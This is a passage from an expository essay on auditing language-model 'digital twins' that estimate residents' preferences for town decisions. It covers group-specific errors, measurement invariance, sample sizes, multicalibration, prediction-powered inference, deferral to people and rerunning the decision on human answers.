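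The objection also assumes that the model's answers conflict in the same places as people's. This is unknown for the models in the audit, because Ford and colleagues collected no human answers. They call for researchers to ask the people who supply the descriptions the same item and offer-pair questions. If each person's answers were consistent where the model's conflicted, the conflicts would be the model's error, and the person's answers would show which format came closer. If people's answers conflicted in the same places and the same direction, the model would be reproducing something real about how people answer. If people were as inconsistent as the model but on different pairs of offers, the similar failure rates would be no defence of the model.

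## Finding errors that differ between groups

A model can do well on every test described so far and still be wrong about one group. Suppose 100 residents must choose between two projects, X and Y. The 60 who live on the west side gain 1 each from X and nothing from Y, while the 40 on the east side gain 2 each from Y and nothing from X. Y has the larger total, 80 to 60. If the model estimates the east-siders' gains at half their true size, Y's total falls to 40 and X wins. The model would still rank the projects correctly for every resident and predict all their choices between the two.

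Even the average estimate can be perfect. If the model also gives each west-sider about 1.67 for X instead of 1, the average imputed gain is 1.4, exactly the true average, and X wins by 100 to 40. The errors on the two sides of town cancel out in the average but not in the decision. (Nash's solution ignores this kind of rescaling, but the town adds up scores.)

### Four ways to be wrong about a group

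Four east-siders have true utilities of 20, 40, 60 and 80 for the clinic, which we can know because the example is invented. The table shows four ways a model could get these utilities wrong, with "spread" meaning the standard deviation.

| Kind of error | Estimates | Average signed error | Slope of true values on estimates | Spread of errors | Spread of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 22 |
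| Shift | 5, 25, 45, 65 | −15 | 1 | 0 | 22 |
| Compression | 35, 45, 55, 65 | 0 | 2 | 11 | 11 |
| Random error | 40, 20, 80, 60 | 0 | 0.6 | 20 | 22 |
| Group stereotype | 50, 50, 50, 50 | 0 | None | 22 | 0 |

A shift moves the whole group up or down. The test for it is the signed mean error, which lets overestimates and underestimates cancel within the group so that only the lean in one direction remains:

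signed mean error for group g = (1/N_g) × Σ (imputed value − reported value),

where N_g is the number of people in the group. *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (2026) applies this measure to simulated social networks, to see whether they give people of a certain age, race or religion too much or too little contact with supporters of each party. The study leaves out groups with fewer than five members. The town would need a much higher minimum, because if errors vary by 25 points from person to person, an average over five people has a standard error of about 11 points.

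Compression pulls the estimates together, so strong feelings look milder than they are. The signed mean error can miss this completely, as it does in the table. The test is to fit a line within each group that predicts people's answers from their estimates. A slope of 1 means that residents whose estimates are 10 points higher give answers that are 10 points higher on average. A slope of 2 means that the model has halved the differences between residents. Random error in the estimates pushes the slope below 1, so a model that both compresses and scatters its estimates could still have a slope near 1.

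When a line is fitted to predict people's answers from a model's estimates, a model that has everyone's stable value exactly right will have a slope of 1, however noisy the answers are. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, instead regressed the twins' errors on people's answers. All the slopes were negative across the 17 tasks they studied from Twin-2K-500, meaning that the twins tended to overestimate people with low answers and underestimate people with high ones. Compression could cause this pattern, but so could noise in people's answers. Someone who happens to answer unusually high one day will seem underestimated, even by the ideal model. If r is the retest correlation, that model's slope would be −(1 − r), or about −0.39 with the 0.612 that Ahn and colleagues found.

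A model may also be less accurate for one group. Comparing raw errors isn't a fair test of this, because some groups may answer less consistently than others. Suppose answers have a variance of 625 on both sides of town (a standard deviation of 25 points), and the retest correlation is 0.5 on the east side and 0.8 on the west. Noise then accounts for 312.5 of the variance in the east and 125 in the west. If the model's average squared error is 500 for east-siders and 312.5 for west-siders, it looks much less accurate for the east. But subtracting the noise leaves 187.5 for both, so the model is equally good at estimating the stable part of each side's answers. This assumes the noise is unrelated to the model's estimates. It also requires a retest on each side of town, because one overall retest figure wouldn't show the difference in consistency.

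A model that stereotypes a group gives each person the opinions of a typical member. Ana, for example, gets the opinions of an average east-sider of her age. The test for this compares the spread of estimates within the group with the spread of its members' answers, after allowing for noise in the answers. With a retest correlation of 0.612, an ideal model's estimates would have √0.612, or 78 percent, of the spread of people's answers.

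Estimates can have a smaller spread than that without being faulty. A model with little information about Ana should give her an estimate close to her group's average, because that minimizes its expected error, and its slope will still be 1. If all the estimates are cautious in this way, the town's totals will be right. But Ana could reasonably object to an estimate that mostly describes her neighbours, and the rules that depend on who wants what will still give wrong results.

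Peng and colleagues looked for stereotyping by comparing twins given a person's full record with twins given only demographics. The two differed by 0.132 of the scale on average, about half the distance between the full-record twins and the people. They take this as evidence that the twins rely heavily on demographics. I'd treat it as suggestive, because people's answers contain noise and vary more than any model's. Two versions of one model would therefore tend to be closer to each other than to a person, even if neither used stereotypes.

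Changing the profile is a more direct test. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) swaps one demographic field at a time and measures how the answers change. The models respond to every field they receive, producing demographic effects that human data don't support. The town could change only Ana's recorded religion, keep her answers to twenty questions about local spending the same, and see whether her estimated utility for the park changes. A large change would suggest that the estimate depends too much on the label. But Zhang and Ma point out that telling a model someone is 65 may also bring in assumptions about retirement, health and income, so a change in the answer can't be attributed to age alone.

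### Which groups the models get wrong

In September 2026 the Pew Research Center published an experiment on whether AI-generated survey data can reproduce the results of high-quality opinion polls. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026) found that surveys using digital twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. One chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the simulated respondents tended to exaggerate differences between demographic groups and to make some answers look nearly universal.

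Peng and colleagues found that twins' answers vary too little, but a model with this problem can still exaggerate differences between groups. Suppose the two sides of town are equally large, the east averages 55 for the clinic and the west 45, and answers on each side have a spread of 25. A model that stereotypes might give averages of 65 and 35, with a spread of only 8 on each side. This triples the difference between the groups, from 10 points to 30, but the overall spread of the model's estimates is 17, compared with 25.5 for the residents. Someone who looked only at the overall spread would conclude that the model makes people too similar, and would miss that it also exaggerates how much the two sides disagree.

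Other studies find that models make groups look more alike than they are. *Necessary for What?* (2026) varied the profiles given to models in American surveys and found that the models kept differences in people's circumstances but flattened or reversed differences in attitudes, most sharply for religion and ethnic origin. Such a model could correctly estimate which residents own cars but misjudge how much they care about a car park.

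*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) suggests that models compress or exaggerate the differences between groups depending on the topic. Ratto compared three leading models with ten American and Canadian surveys on seven topics, from health to crime. The models erased differences in reported access to services, for example, but exaggerated differences by education, sex and race on some questions. They rarely matched the surveys on which groups differed most. Overall, their answers for specific groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. The models were also less accurate for people who had less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities.

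Different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so the town can't look up a correction for, say, low-income residents and apply it to whichever model it uses. It would have to measure the error for its own model and questions.

A model can estimate overall results fairly well while making large errors for individual groups. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* tested a system that was off by 6.6 points on overall results but by 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Its estimates for every group were too close to an even split. When groups lean in opposite directions, such errors partly cancel in the overall result. For example, suppose 90 percent of Democrats and 10 percent of Republicans support a policy, and the parties are equally large. A model that puts support at 76 and 22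 percent is off by 14 and 12 points, but its overall estimate of 49 percent is only one point below the true figure of 50 percent.

Adding simulated respondents barely reduces the error, which fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points when Verasight went from 500 to 5,000 of them. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* summarizes an earlier test in which overall results for common political questions were within four points of the human ones, but the error for subgroups averaged 10 points and could reach 30 for the smallest.

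Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in these results. Some of the measured error for small groups also comes from sampling error in the poll. If a poll contains 50 people from a group that is evenly split, it will miss the group's true figure by nearly 6 points on average, so even a perfect model would appear to be off by that much. With 500 people, the figure is under 2 points. An audit that doesn't allow for this will tend to make models look worst for the smallest groups.

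Peng and colleagues measured each twin's accuracy and trained a statistical model to predict it from the participant's answers to 14 demographic questions. They then varied one characteristic at a time while holding the others constant. Twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate political views, and moderate religious attendance.

This analysis was exploratory. It used unsigned errors, so it can't show whether the twins' answers for poorer participants were too high, too low or just scattered. It also didn't adjust for how consistently each group answers. The result for moderates may come from compression. A model that answered 50 to everything would be off by 10 points for people at 40 and 60 and by 40 points for people at 10 and 90, so it would look most accurate for moderates without having any information about them.

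A model's pull towards its own opinion can also bias its estimates against particular groups. In the same 19 studies, twins were more willing than their human counterparts to pay taxes to improve healthcare for everyone. Suppose a model's default for the clinic is 80 and it moves everyone's estimate halfway there. A group that actually averages 70 gets 75 and a group that averages 30 gets 55, so the same formula overestimates the first group by 5 points and the second by 25. This may partly explain the larger errors among Republicans. Their profiles also moved furthest towards the models' defaults in Fulay and colleagues' trustee experiment, though the two studies used very different methods.

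Better information about individuals can narrow the gaps in accuracy between groups. In the original version of their study, Park and colleagues compared the groups their model predicted best and worst. On the General Social Survey, the difference in accuracy between political ideologies was about 12 percentage points when the model had only demographics and about 8 when it had two-hour interviews. The difference between racial groups fell from 3.3 to 2.1 points, and the difference between men and women changed little. We'd expect this if stereotyping causes much of the disparity, because a model given only the word "conservative" has to guess the rest, and an interview replaces some of the guesses. But the interviews removed only a little over a third of the political and racial gaps, so the town can't assume that a 15-minute conversation will make its model equally accurate for every group.

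### Whether the answers mean the same thing in every group

So far we have judged the model against people's answers. This works only if the answers mean the same thing in each group, a property called measurement invariance.

Suppose the town measures how much residents value green space with three questions: how often they visit the woods, whether they support planting street trees, and whether they would give up parking spaces for a park. A simple model of each answer is

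answer = τ + λη + noise,

where η is how much the person values green space, λ (the loading) is how strongly the answer responds to it, and τ (the intercept) is the answer's starting level. Researchers usually test three levels of invariance, each stricter than the one before:

- Configural invariance means that the same questions belong together in each group. It fails if the parking question reflects love of green space in the west but dependence on a car in the east.
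- Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. If λ for visits to the woods is 0.6 in the west and 0.3 in the east, a 20-point difference in η changes the answer by 12 points in the west and by only 6 in the east.
- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal as well. If the woods are a long bus ride from the east side, τ might be 20 in the west and 5 in the east. Two people who both value green space at 50 would then answer 50 and 35.

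With metric invariance, the two sides share a unit, so the town can compare differences between people, such as whether longer commutes go with a greater liking for parks. To compare the averages, it also needs scalar invariance. If the intercepts differ and a language model treats park visits as a direct measure of liking, it will estimate that east-siders care less about parks, when they visit less because they live further from one.

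Zhang and Ma tested configural and metric invariance between people and their digital twins, using two personality questionnaires, four language models and different amounts of personal information. In their version of the test, questions are points in a network, with one network for people and one for twins. Configural invariance means that questions about the same trait, such as extraversion, form the same cluster in both networks. Metric invariance means that each question also contributes as much to its cluster in one network as in the other.

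The twins' clusters often matched the human ones. On the first questionnaire, Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced the expected five traits whatever information it was given, while Qwen 3.5 Plus matched the human structure in only one condition. But no comparison on this questionnaire achieved metric invariance, and more than half of the questions had significantly different loadings, which were often stronger in the twins. On the second questionnaire, every comparison achieved partial metric invariance, and loadings differed for fewer than half of the questions.

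A stronger loading means that a twin's answers are more consistent with each other than a person's are. A sociable person may still hate parties, but their twin is more likely to give sociable answers to every question. A person and a twin can therefore get the same trait score from different patterns of answers, and Zhang and Ma warn against treating the two scores as interchangeable.

Their comparison is between people and twins, not between groups of people. For the town, the useful version would have four sets of answers, from the residents and the twins on each side. If the twins' loadings matched the residents' in the west but not in the east, the model would be applying the west side's way of answering to everyone. (With Republicans or Black adults in place of the east side, the same design would help explain errors like the ones in the Pew study.)

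Invariance tests require several questions about one underlying thing, so the town can't apply them to a single rating of the clinic. They also can detect a question that works differently for one group only by comparing it with the other questions. If east-siders answer every question 10 points lower than other residents who feel just as strongly, the test will attribute the whole difference to η, and east-siders will appear to care less than they do.

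### Separating the model's errors from the way people use the scale

Suppose east-siders rate the clinic at 50 on average, and the model estimates 65. The model may be overestimating how much they want the clinic. Or it may be right about that, and east-siders may give lower ratings than other people who want the clinic just as much. We can't tell which explanation is correct from the ratings alone.

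The reverse case is more worrying because it goes undetected. If east-siders are reserved raters and the model predicts their ratings perfectly, every held-out test will show zero error, but the town's total will still give them too little weight.

Anchoring vignettes are the usual way to find out how people use a scale. Everyone rates the same invented people as well as themselves. The town might describe Rosa, who takes her mother on a two-hour bus trip to a doctor every week, and Tom, who is healthy and sees a doctor every few years. It would then ask residents how much a clinic would matter to Rosa and to Tom.

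| | Rosa | Tom | Own rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| West side's average | 80 | 20 | 40 |
| East side's average | 65 | 20 | 50 |

Tom and Rosa are 60 points apart in the west side's ratings and 45 in the east side's, so one east-side point equals 4/3 west-side points. The east side's own rating of 50 is 30 points above Tom's. That is 40 points on the west side's scale, which makes the rating 60. If the model rates Tom at 20 and Rosa at 80, it uses the west side's scale. The difference in scales then accounts for 10 points of the 15-point gap, and the other 5 are the model's error.

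Gary King and colleagues introduced the method to political science in 2004. When they asked people how much say they had in government, respondents in China rated themselves higher than respondents in Mexico did, but correcting the ratings with vignettes reversed the order.

The correction depends on two assumptions. The first is that people use the scale the same way for Rosa as for themselves, which would be false if east-siders are modest about their own needs but generous about a stranger's. The second is that both groups picture the same situation. East-siders who make that bus trip may know it involves a long wait in the rain, or they may think of two hours as normal. Even if both assumptions hold, vignettes only show which number each group gives a situation, not whether Rosa's situation would feel equally bad to someone from either side.

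Money avoids the ambiguity of ratings because a dollar is the same unit on every form, whereas people may interpret a 0-to-100 scale differently. If the model underestimates what east-siders will pay for a clinic by 30 percent and what west-siders will pay by 5 percent, the difference is an error in predicting payments, provided that the payments are real or that both groups overstate hypothetical ones to the same degree.

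Payments still can't show which group cares more, because incomes differ. If a household with an income of $30,000 would pay $60 and one with an income of $90,000 would pay $120, the second would pay twice as much, but the first would pay a larger share of its income (0.2 percent compared with 0.13 percent).

Choices can help locate the problem because they don't involve a rating scale. If the model predicts lottery choices equally well on both sides of town but misses the east side's ratings by 15 points, the most likely explanation is that east-siders use the rating scale differently. If it also mispredicts their lottery choices, its estimates of the strength of their preferences are probably wrong.

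### An audit of the town's model

The town could run two checks at almost no cost before surveying anyone. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) proposes checking whether a model's "average" opinion is a weighted average of the opinions it attributes to groups. If the model puts the east side at 40 and the west at 60 but the average resident at 75, at least one figure is wrong. The town could also run the audit on questions from its past surveys, as *Necessary for What?* recommends to survey organizations. However, a model can pass the first check even if its estimates for both groups are badly wrong, and old questions may be easier for it than new ones.

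A proper audit needs answers from people in each group. *Plausible but Not Valid* warns against using synthetic respondents instead, since an audit could certify a system as unbiased using data that is itself demographically biased.

The town should choose the groups before it looks at the errors, and include combinations of traits. Suppose the model underestimates younger east-siders and older west-siders by 10 points and overestimates older east-siders and younger west-siders by the same amount. If the four groups are equally large, the average error is zero for each side of town and each age group, so the town would find the problem only by checking the combinations.

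Next comes the choice of what to measure. Since a constant added to all of Ana's scores doesn't affect the result, what matters to a sum is the error in the difference between two proposals:

(imputed clinic − imputed park) − (reported clinic − reported park).

The town would average this within each group and compare the averages. It would also compare the slope and the within-group spread, because a group's estimates may be right on average but still compressed or stereotyped.

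How many people it needs depends on how much the errors vary. If they have a spread of 25 points and each group has n people, the standard error of the difference between two groups' average errors is

25 × √(2/n),

which is 2.5 points for 200 people per group. By the usual 95 percent standard, a difference has to be about 5 points to count as significant. If the true difference is exactly 5, chance will push the observed one below that line about half the time. For the town to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference, it has to be about 7 points.

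More comparisons raise the chance of a false alarm. If a model has no group differences, 20 independent tests at the 5 percent threshold have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. It keeps false alarms rare but makes real differences harder to find.

| People per group | Standard error of a difference | Detectable difference, one test | Detectable difference, 20 tests |
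|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5 | 14 | 19 |
| 200 | 2.5 | 7 | 10 |
| 800 | 1.25 | 3.5 | 5 |

The last two columns give the size of difference the town would detect 80 percent of the time. Precision depends on the number of people, not the number of answers. Asking 50 east-siders ten questions each gives less precision than asking 500 residents one question each, because one person's errors tend to go in the same direction.

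Dividing a sample by several traits at once quickly makes the groups small. If a survey of 1,000 people is divided by two sides of town, two levels of education and three age bands, each of the 12 groups has about 83 people. The smallest detectable difference between two groups is about 11 points, before any correction. If the town is worried about a small group, it should survey more of that group's members than a random sample would be likely to include.

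A non-significant result doesn't show that the model is fair. The town could decide beforehand that a difference of up to 5 points is acceptable, then check whether the whole confidence interval lies within that limit. With 200 people per group, the interval extends 4.9 points on either side of the estimate, so the model would pass only if the observed difference were almost zero.

### Searching for groups that nobody listed

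An audit of chosen groups can miss one that nobody thought to include, such as older renters without a car. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced in 2018, replaces the short list with a search over a very large collection of overlapping groups. It requires that, for every group in the collection and every imputed value v,

average (reported value − v) ≈ 0 among members whose imputed value is about v.

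For example, among older renters whose utility for the clinic the model estimates at about 60, the average answer should be about 60. Because the condition applies at each value separately, it detects compression as well as shifts. In the compressed row of the first table, the resident with an estimate of 35 has a utility of 20, and the resident with an estimate of 65 has a utility of 80. The average error is zero, but the estimates fail the condition at both values.

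The method also corrects the errors it finds. It searches for a group and a value where the average error is too large, shifts those estimates to remove that error, and searches again. If it corrects an error of 8 points for a tenth of the residents, the average squared error over the whole town falls by 0.1 × 8², or 6.4. Every correction reduces the squared error by at least a minimum amount, so the process has to end. It needs many human answers, and the town should check the result on answers that the search didn't use, because a search through thousands of groups will find some whose errors look large by chance. The method can't correct errors in very small groups, because they have too few answers to estimate those errors.

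Multicalibration doesn't fix the problem with rating scales. It adjusts estimates until they match people's reported answers, so if east-siders use lower numbers for the same feelings, their estimates will be lower too. It also doesn't rule out stereotypes. A model that gives everyone on each side of town that side's average is perfectly calibrated for both sides, and it will fail a multicalibration test only if the collection includes groups that subdivide either side.

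Suchecki and Florès describe the respondent coverage gap, a measure by Kumagae and Kaneko that can be used to find missing people without defining any groups. It measures how far each real respondent's whole set of answers is from the nearest simulated set, relative to the distances between real people. On two American social surveys, all six language models left some respondents without a close match. Under the main settings, they also did worse than a simple baseline that draws each answer independently, in proportion to how many people gave it. The town could apply the same measure to its residents and their twins, then interview the residents furthest from any twin to find out what the model has missed.

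## Checking estimates with a human sample and testing the decisions they produce

A town can use the answers it collects to audit its model to correct the model's averages too. Suppose the model's estimates of how the town's 5,000 residents would rate the clinic average 62. The town picks 200 residents at random and asks them to rate the clinic. Their ratings average 58, while the model's estimates for the same 200 people average 63, so the model overestimates their ratings by 5 points on average. Subtracting 5 from 62 gives a corrected average of 57 for the whole town.

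Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, present this as a general way to combine many cheap predictions with a few trusted measurements:

corrected average = average of all imputed values + average of (reported value − imputed value) in the sample.

The method makes no assumptions about the model, which can be biased in any direction for any reason. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula under the name "difference estimator". However, the method needs a random sample. If residents who want a clinic are more likely to reply, the −5 reflects the model's errors for those residents and may be wrong for everyone else.

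The town also has to correct each proposal separately, since subtracting 5 from all three would leave the winner unchanged. The method also works for other statistics, such as the median. Suppose the model estimates that half of all residents would rate the clinic 60 or lower. If the share of the sample who answer 60 or lower is 10 percentage points higher than the model estimated for those same people, then about 60 percent of all residents are at or below 60, so the median is lower than the model's estimate.

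### How many people the model is worth

The town could have ignored the model and used the sample's average of 58. The correction lowers this to 57 because the model's estimates average a point higher for the sample than for the whole town, which suggests that the sample included slightly too many people who want a clinic. This adjustment helps only if the model can distinguish those people from their neighbours. Otherwise, adjusting for the difference just adds noise.

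*PPI++* (2023) therefore gives the adjustment a weight, λ:

estimate = sample's average answer + λ × (model's average for everyone − model's average for the sample).

A weight of 1 gives 57, a weight of 0 gives 58, and a weight of 0.2 gives 57.8. The best weight depends on ρ, the correlation across people between the model's estimates and their answers. With many predictions and the best weight, the variance of the weighted estimate falls by a fraction ρ², so n human answers give the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) answers used alone. The table applies this to 200 answers, assuming the model's estimates vary as much as the answers.

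| Correlation | Worth of 200 answers, best weight | Worth of 200 answers, weight of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 208 | 125 |
| 0.5 | 267 | 200 |
| 0.7 | 392 | 333 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 | 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.2, about what Peng and colleagues' twins achieved, adds the equivalent of eight people to a sample of 200. With a weight of 1, the same model would make the town's estimate worse than using no model. The correlation of 0.59 in Kinzinger and Hartmann's German panel would make 200 people equivalent to 307. Noise in people's answers limits what any model can add. With the retest correlation of 0.612 from Twin-2K-500, a model that predicted everyone's stable value exactly would make 200 people equivalent to about 515.

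Imputing values for more residents barely improves the precision of the estimate. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) splits the variance into a part from the predictions, which shrinks as their number grows, and a part from the human sample, which doesn't. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points and the town wants a 95 percent margin of error of 3 points, it needs to survey about 267 people without a model and 256 with a model whose predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers, however many residents the model covers.

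Even that small saving requires the town to know the best weight. In practice it has to estimate the weight from the same human answers, and *No Free Lunch* (2025) shows that error in this estimate can make the result worse than using the human answers alone. For normally distributed data, the model helps only if the correlation exceeds roughly 1/√n, which is about 0.07 with 200 people and 0.2 with 25.

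### Resembling people and replacing them

A model can resemble people closely and still be of no use for this purpose. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, distinguish twins that resemble people from twins that can replace some of the measurements. A twin resembles people if its averages and experimental effects match theirs, but it can replace measurements only if it predicts who will answer above the average and who below.

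They tested this on 12 classic experiments in Twin-2K-500, each with two versions of a question. Before correlating people's answers with their twins' answers, they subtracted the average answer for each version. Otherwise, twins could raise the correlation just by giving higher answers to whichever version drew higher answers on average.

In an experiment on framing, people's answers to the two versions differed by 0.76 standard deviations and their language-model twins' answers by 0.94, so the twins reproduced the effect fairly well. But the correlation between people's answers and their own twins' was 0.003. In an experiment on how people weigh proportions against absolute numbers, the correlation was 0.26, the highest of the 12 experiments, although the twins' effect pointed in the wrong direction. The median correlation was 0.028. Even with a correlation of 0.26, adding the twins' answers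 to a sample of 200 people would make the estimate only about as precise as one from 214 people.

Wang and colleagues then considered a study that had recruited 90 percent of its intended participants and tested whether the twins could make up for the missing tenth. This requires a correlation above about 0.32 (ρ² above 0.1). The twins failed to do so in all 500 simulated attempts for each experiment at its original size. In a smaller design with 114 of 128 intended participants, the best experiment passed the initial check in 17.8 percent of attempts. But the variance in those attempts fell by an average of only 2.9 percent, far less than the 11 percent needed, so they probably passed because the correlation was overestimated in a small sample.

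The records may have contained little relevant to these experiments, so Wang and colleagues tried a study of how badly American Democrats and Republicans misjudge each other's hostility, where knowing someone's party should help. The correlations were higher, up to 0.22 for GPT-5.4, but the variance fell by at most 6.9 percent, even with a weight calculated from the full human sample.

Human answers corrected the models' averages. With 500 answers, GPT-4.1 mini's average error on the gaps between the parties fell from 46.6 points to 3.5. The answers could not make up for what the models didn't know about individuals, and estimating the weight from a limited number of answers often made the results less precise. The researchers applied the correction to people who had never answered these questions, so the 3.5-point error measures agreement with the original survey. A town that used a neighbouring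 town's correction would likewise have no evidence that the correction fitted its own residents.

Predictions may help more when a survey covers many proposals with only a few answers each. In the Brazilian study of policy choices, Gudiño-Rosero found that adding predictions improved on the human sample alone when the sample covered less than 30 percent of participants.

### Why a corrected average leaves individual estimates wrong

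A correct average is enough for a rule that adds up scores. The Nash bargaining rule depends on each person's own utilities, and correcting the average does not fix errors in those. Suppose Fay and Gus, two more residents, must choose between a clinic and a shared garden, and each gets a utility of 0 if they don't agree. The model's estimates are right for the garden but wrong for the clinic. The town subtracts the model's average error of 5 points from both clinic estimates.

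| | Fay | Gus | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, model's estimates | 65 | 59 | 124 | 3,835 |
| Clinic, corrected estimates | 60 | 54 | 114 | 3,240 |
| Clinic, true utilities | 90 | 24 | 114 | 2,160 |
| Garden, true utilities | 50 | 50 | 100 | 2,500 |

The corrected sum is exactly right, but the product is too high, so the rule picks the clinic when it should pick the garden, and Gus gets 24 instead of 50. The town learned the model's average error from the sample, but it can't infer the error for Gus from that average.

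The town could also use the sample to rescale individual estimates, but if the model is weak, this would move nearly everyone's estimate close to the human average of 57. For example, if estimates and answers have the same spread and correlate at 0.2, the best guess for a resident whom the model puts 25 points above its average is only 5 points above the human average. A sample is also least necessary for a bargain between a few people, because the town can ask all of them.

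### Asking the person when the model is unsure

Deferral is meant to save people's time. The system answers a question for a person when it is confident and asks them when it isn't. *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (Chan, Di and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 88 people who take online surveys for pay. Each participant answered 25 demographic questions and three surveys on subjects such as crime, health and immigration. GPT-4o, an older model, then predicted their answers to 43 more questions on a seven-point scale.

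The researchers measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its chosen number. They used the twin's answer when this probability was above 75 percent and asked the participant when it was below. To check the twin, they also had participants answer the questions where they had used its answer, without seeing that answer first.

| | Share of questions | Average confidence | Average error in points |
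|---|---|---|---|
| Twin answered | 51.1% | 88.8% | 0.97 |
| Deferred to the person | 48.9% | 51.0% | 1.47 |
| All questions | 100% | 70.4% | 1.22 |

The twin's confidence tracked its error: its predictions were half a point worse on the questions it deferred than on those it answered. If we count the deferred answers as free of error because participants gave them, the average error over the whole questionnaire is about 0.5 points, with people answering only half the questions.

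The twin's confidence was too high. If 88.8 percent confidence meant being right 88.8 percent of the time, the twin would have been wrong on 11.2 percent of the questions it kept. No error can exceed 6 points on this scale, so the average error would have been at most 0.112 × 6 = 0.67 points, but it was 0.97. If a typical miss was 2 points, nearly half of the confident answers were wrong. A town should therefore set its threshold by the errors it observes in its own trial and use the percentage only to sort questions.

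The study also doesn't show whether the model's confidence came from information about the person or from nearly everyone answering the question the same way. Comparing the twin with the average human answer, separately for kept and deferred questions, would help settle this. If the confidence comes only from general agreement, the model will answer the questions on which people agree and defer the divisive ones to humans. That is still a sensible way to divide the questions, but it doesn't make the model a good representative of anyone whose answers are unusual.

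For a collective decision, the town should also consider whether a resident's answer could change the result. Replacing the model's estimate with one resident's own scores can shift the gap between the park and the clinic by at most 200 points, from 100 in favour of one to 100 in favour of the other. If the park leads by 1,000 points and the model is unsure about three residents, asking them can't change the winner. If the park leads by 20, it may be worth asking even residents whose scores the model is fairly confident about.

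Deferred answers are a poor substitute for the random sample that a correction needs, because the system defers the questions that are hard to predict. In Chan and colleagues' study, the twin's error was 1.47 points on the deferred questions and 0.97 on the rest, so the deferred questions alone would have overstated the error in the answers that were kept. The town should ask residents some randomly chosen questions even when the model is confident.

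### Rerunning the decision

Errors of the same size may reverse one decision and leave another unchanged. The town can test the decision itself by running its rule once on the model's estimates and once on what people report, then comparing the winners.

*Generative AI voting* (Majumdar, Elkind and Pournaras, 2024) compared real voters' ballots with ballots that language models, all now outdated, filled in from descriptions of those voters. The data came from American presidential elections and from a vote in the Swiss city of Aarau on how to spend a public budget. The paper measured agreement by comparing the options two at a time. The models' ballots agreed with the voters' 84.5 percent of the time in the two-way American elections. In Aarau, where voters chose among many projects, agreement was only 5.7 percent for the actual vote and 28 percent for a trial vote held beforehand.

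The winning projects matched much better than the ballots did, but the level of agreement depended on the voting rule. Agreement averaged 69.9 percent under two proportional rules. One of them, the method of equal shares, gives each voter an equal part of the budget that can fund only projects they support. Agreement was considerably lower when the city funded the most popular projects until the money ran out. Equal shares tends to fund more projects, which makes matches easier, but it kept most of its advantage in comparisons with equal numbers of winners. Choosing a rule that tolerates errors may therefore protect a decision as much as choosing a better model does, though voters whose ballots were wrong are still misrepresented.

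A system can also add errors when it turns estimates into votes. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes systems that run a model several times for each voter and record the majority answer. If 100 residents each have a 55 percent chance of supporting a levy, and the model estimates this perfectly, the majority answer is "yes" for all of them, so the levy appears to have unanimous support. Adding the probabilities instead gives the correct 55 votes.

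To see what a decision-level test records, suppose Ana, Ben and Chen report their own scores. The model's original scores for them totalled 200 points for the park, 180 for the clinic and 100 for the car park. Their own scores match the model's, except that Ana gives the clinic 75 instead of 60 and Ben gives it 60 instead of 50.

| Scores used | Park | Clinic | Car park | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
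| Model's estimates | 200 | 180 | 100 | Park |
| Residents' own scores | 200 | 205 | 100 | Clinic |
| Model's estimates, middle scores raised | 200 | 232 | 100 | Clinic |
| Model's estimates, middle scores lowered | 200 | 110 | 100 | Park |
| Model's estimates, Ben's scores doubled | 200 | 230 | 200 | Clinic |

The clinic has the higher total on the residents' own scores. Wrongly choosing the park loses only 5 points overall, but the effects are very uneven: Ana gains 25 points and Chen gains 30, while Ben loses 60. The test should therefore record each person's gain or loss as well as the total, and whether the people who lose tend to come from groups that an audit has already flagged.

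The last three rows use the same model scores but change the intensity scale. The third row takes the square root of each score, expressed as a share of 100, and the fourth row squares it. Neither change affects any resident's ranking. The last row gives Ben's preferences twice the weight. The winner depends on which scale the town uses. Choices between lotteries could help the town decide between the third and fourth rows, but whether to double Ben's scores is a policy question.

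A real town would have reported scores for a random subset of residents, say 200. It could draw many groups from these 200, run the rule on each group's imputed scores and again on its reported scores, and record how often the winner changes. Running the rule on all 5,000 residents, with reported scores replacing imputed ones for just the 200, would be a much weaker test because 96 percent of the scores would still come from the model.

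The rate of changes needs two comparisons before it means much:

- People's own answers vary, so the winner might change even between two rounds of human scores. If it changes in 10 percent of groups between rounds and in 12 percent between the model and people, the model adds little instability of its own.
- A very popular proposal will win with almost any estimates. If the park leads by a wide margin, a model that knows nothing about individuals could pass every run, so the town should include close decisions from its past and report the results by margin.

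### Showing people their own estimates

The people an estimate describes have the best claim to judge it. The town could show Ana her row before using it, preferably as a concrete choice. An estimate of 60 for the clinic implies that she would give up a guaranteed clinic for a 70 percent chance of the park and a 30 percent chance of the car park. If the clinic is worth 75 to her, she would refuse that trade, and she is more likely to notice that the trade is wrong than to object to the number 60.

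*AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026) gives examples of what such a review can catch. Twenty people chatted with an AI companion for about a month, and a model then inferred their values from the conversations. One participant found the model had concluded that he cared little about wealth, partly because he had mentioned a cheap kebab. Others discovered they had misread questions on the standard survey used for comparison, so the review also exposed errors in the human answers.

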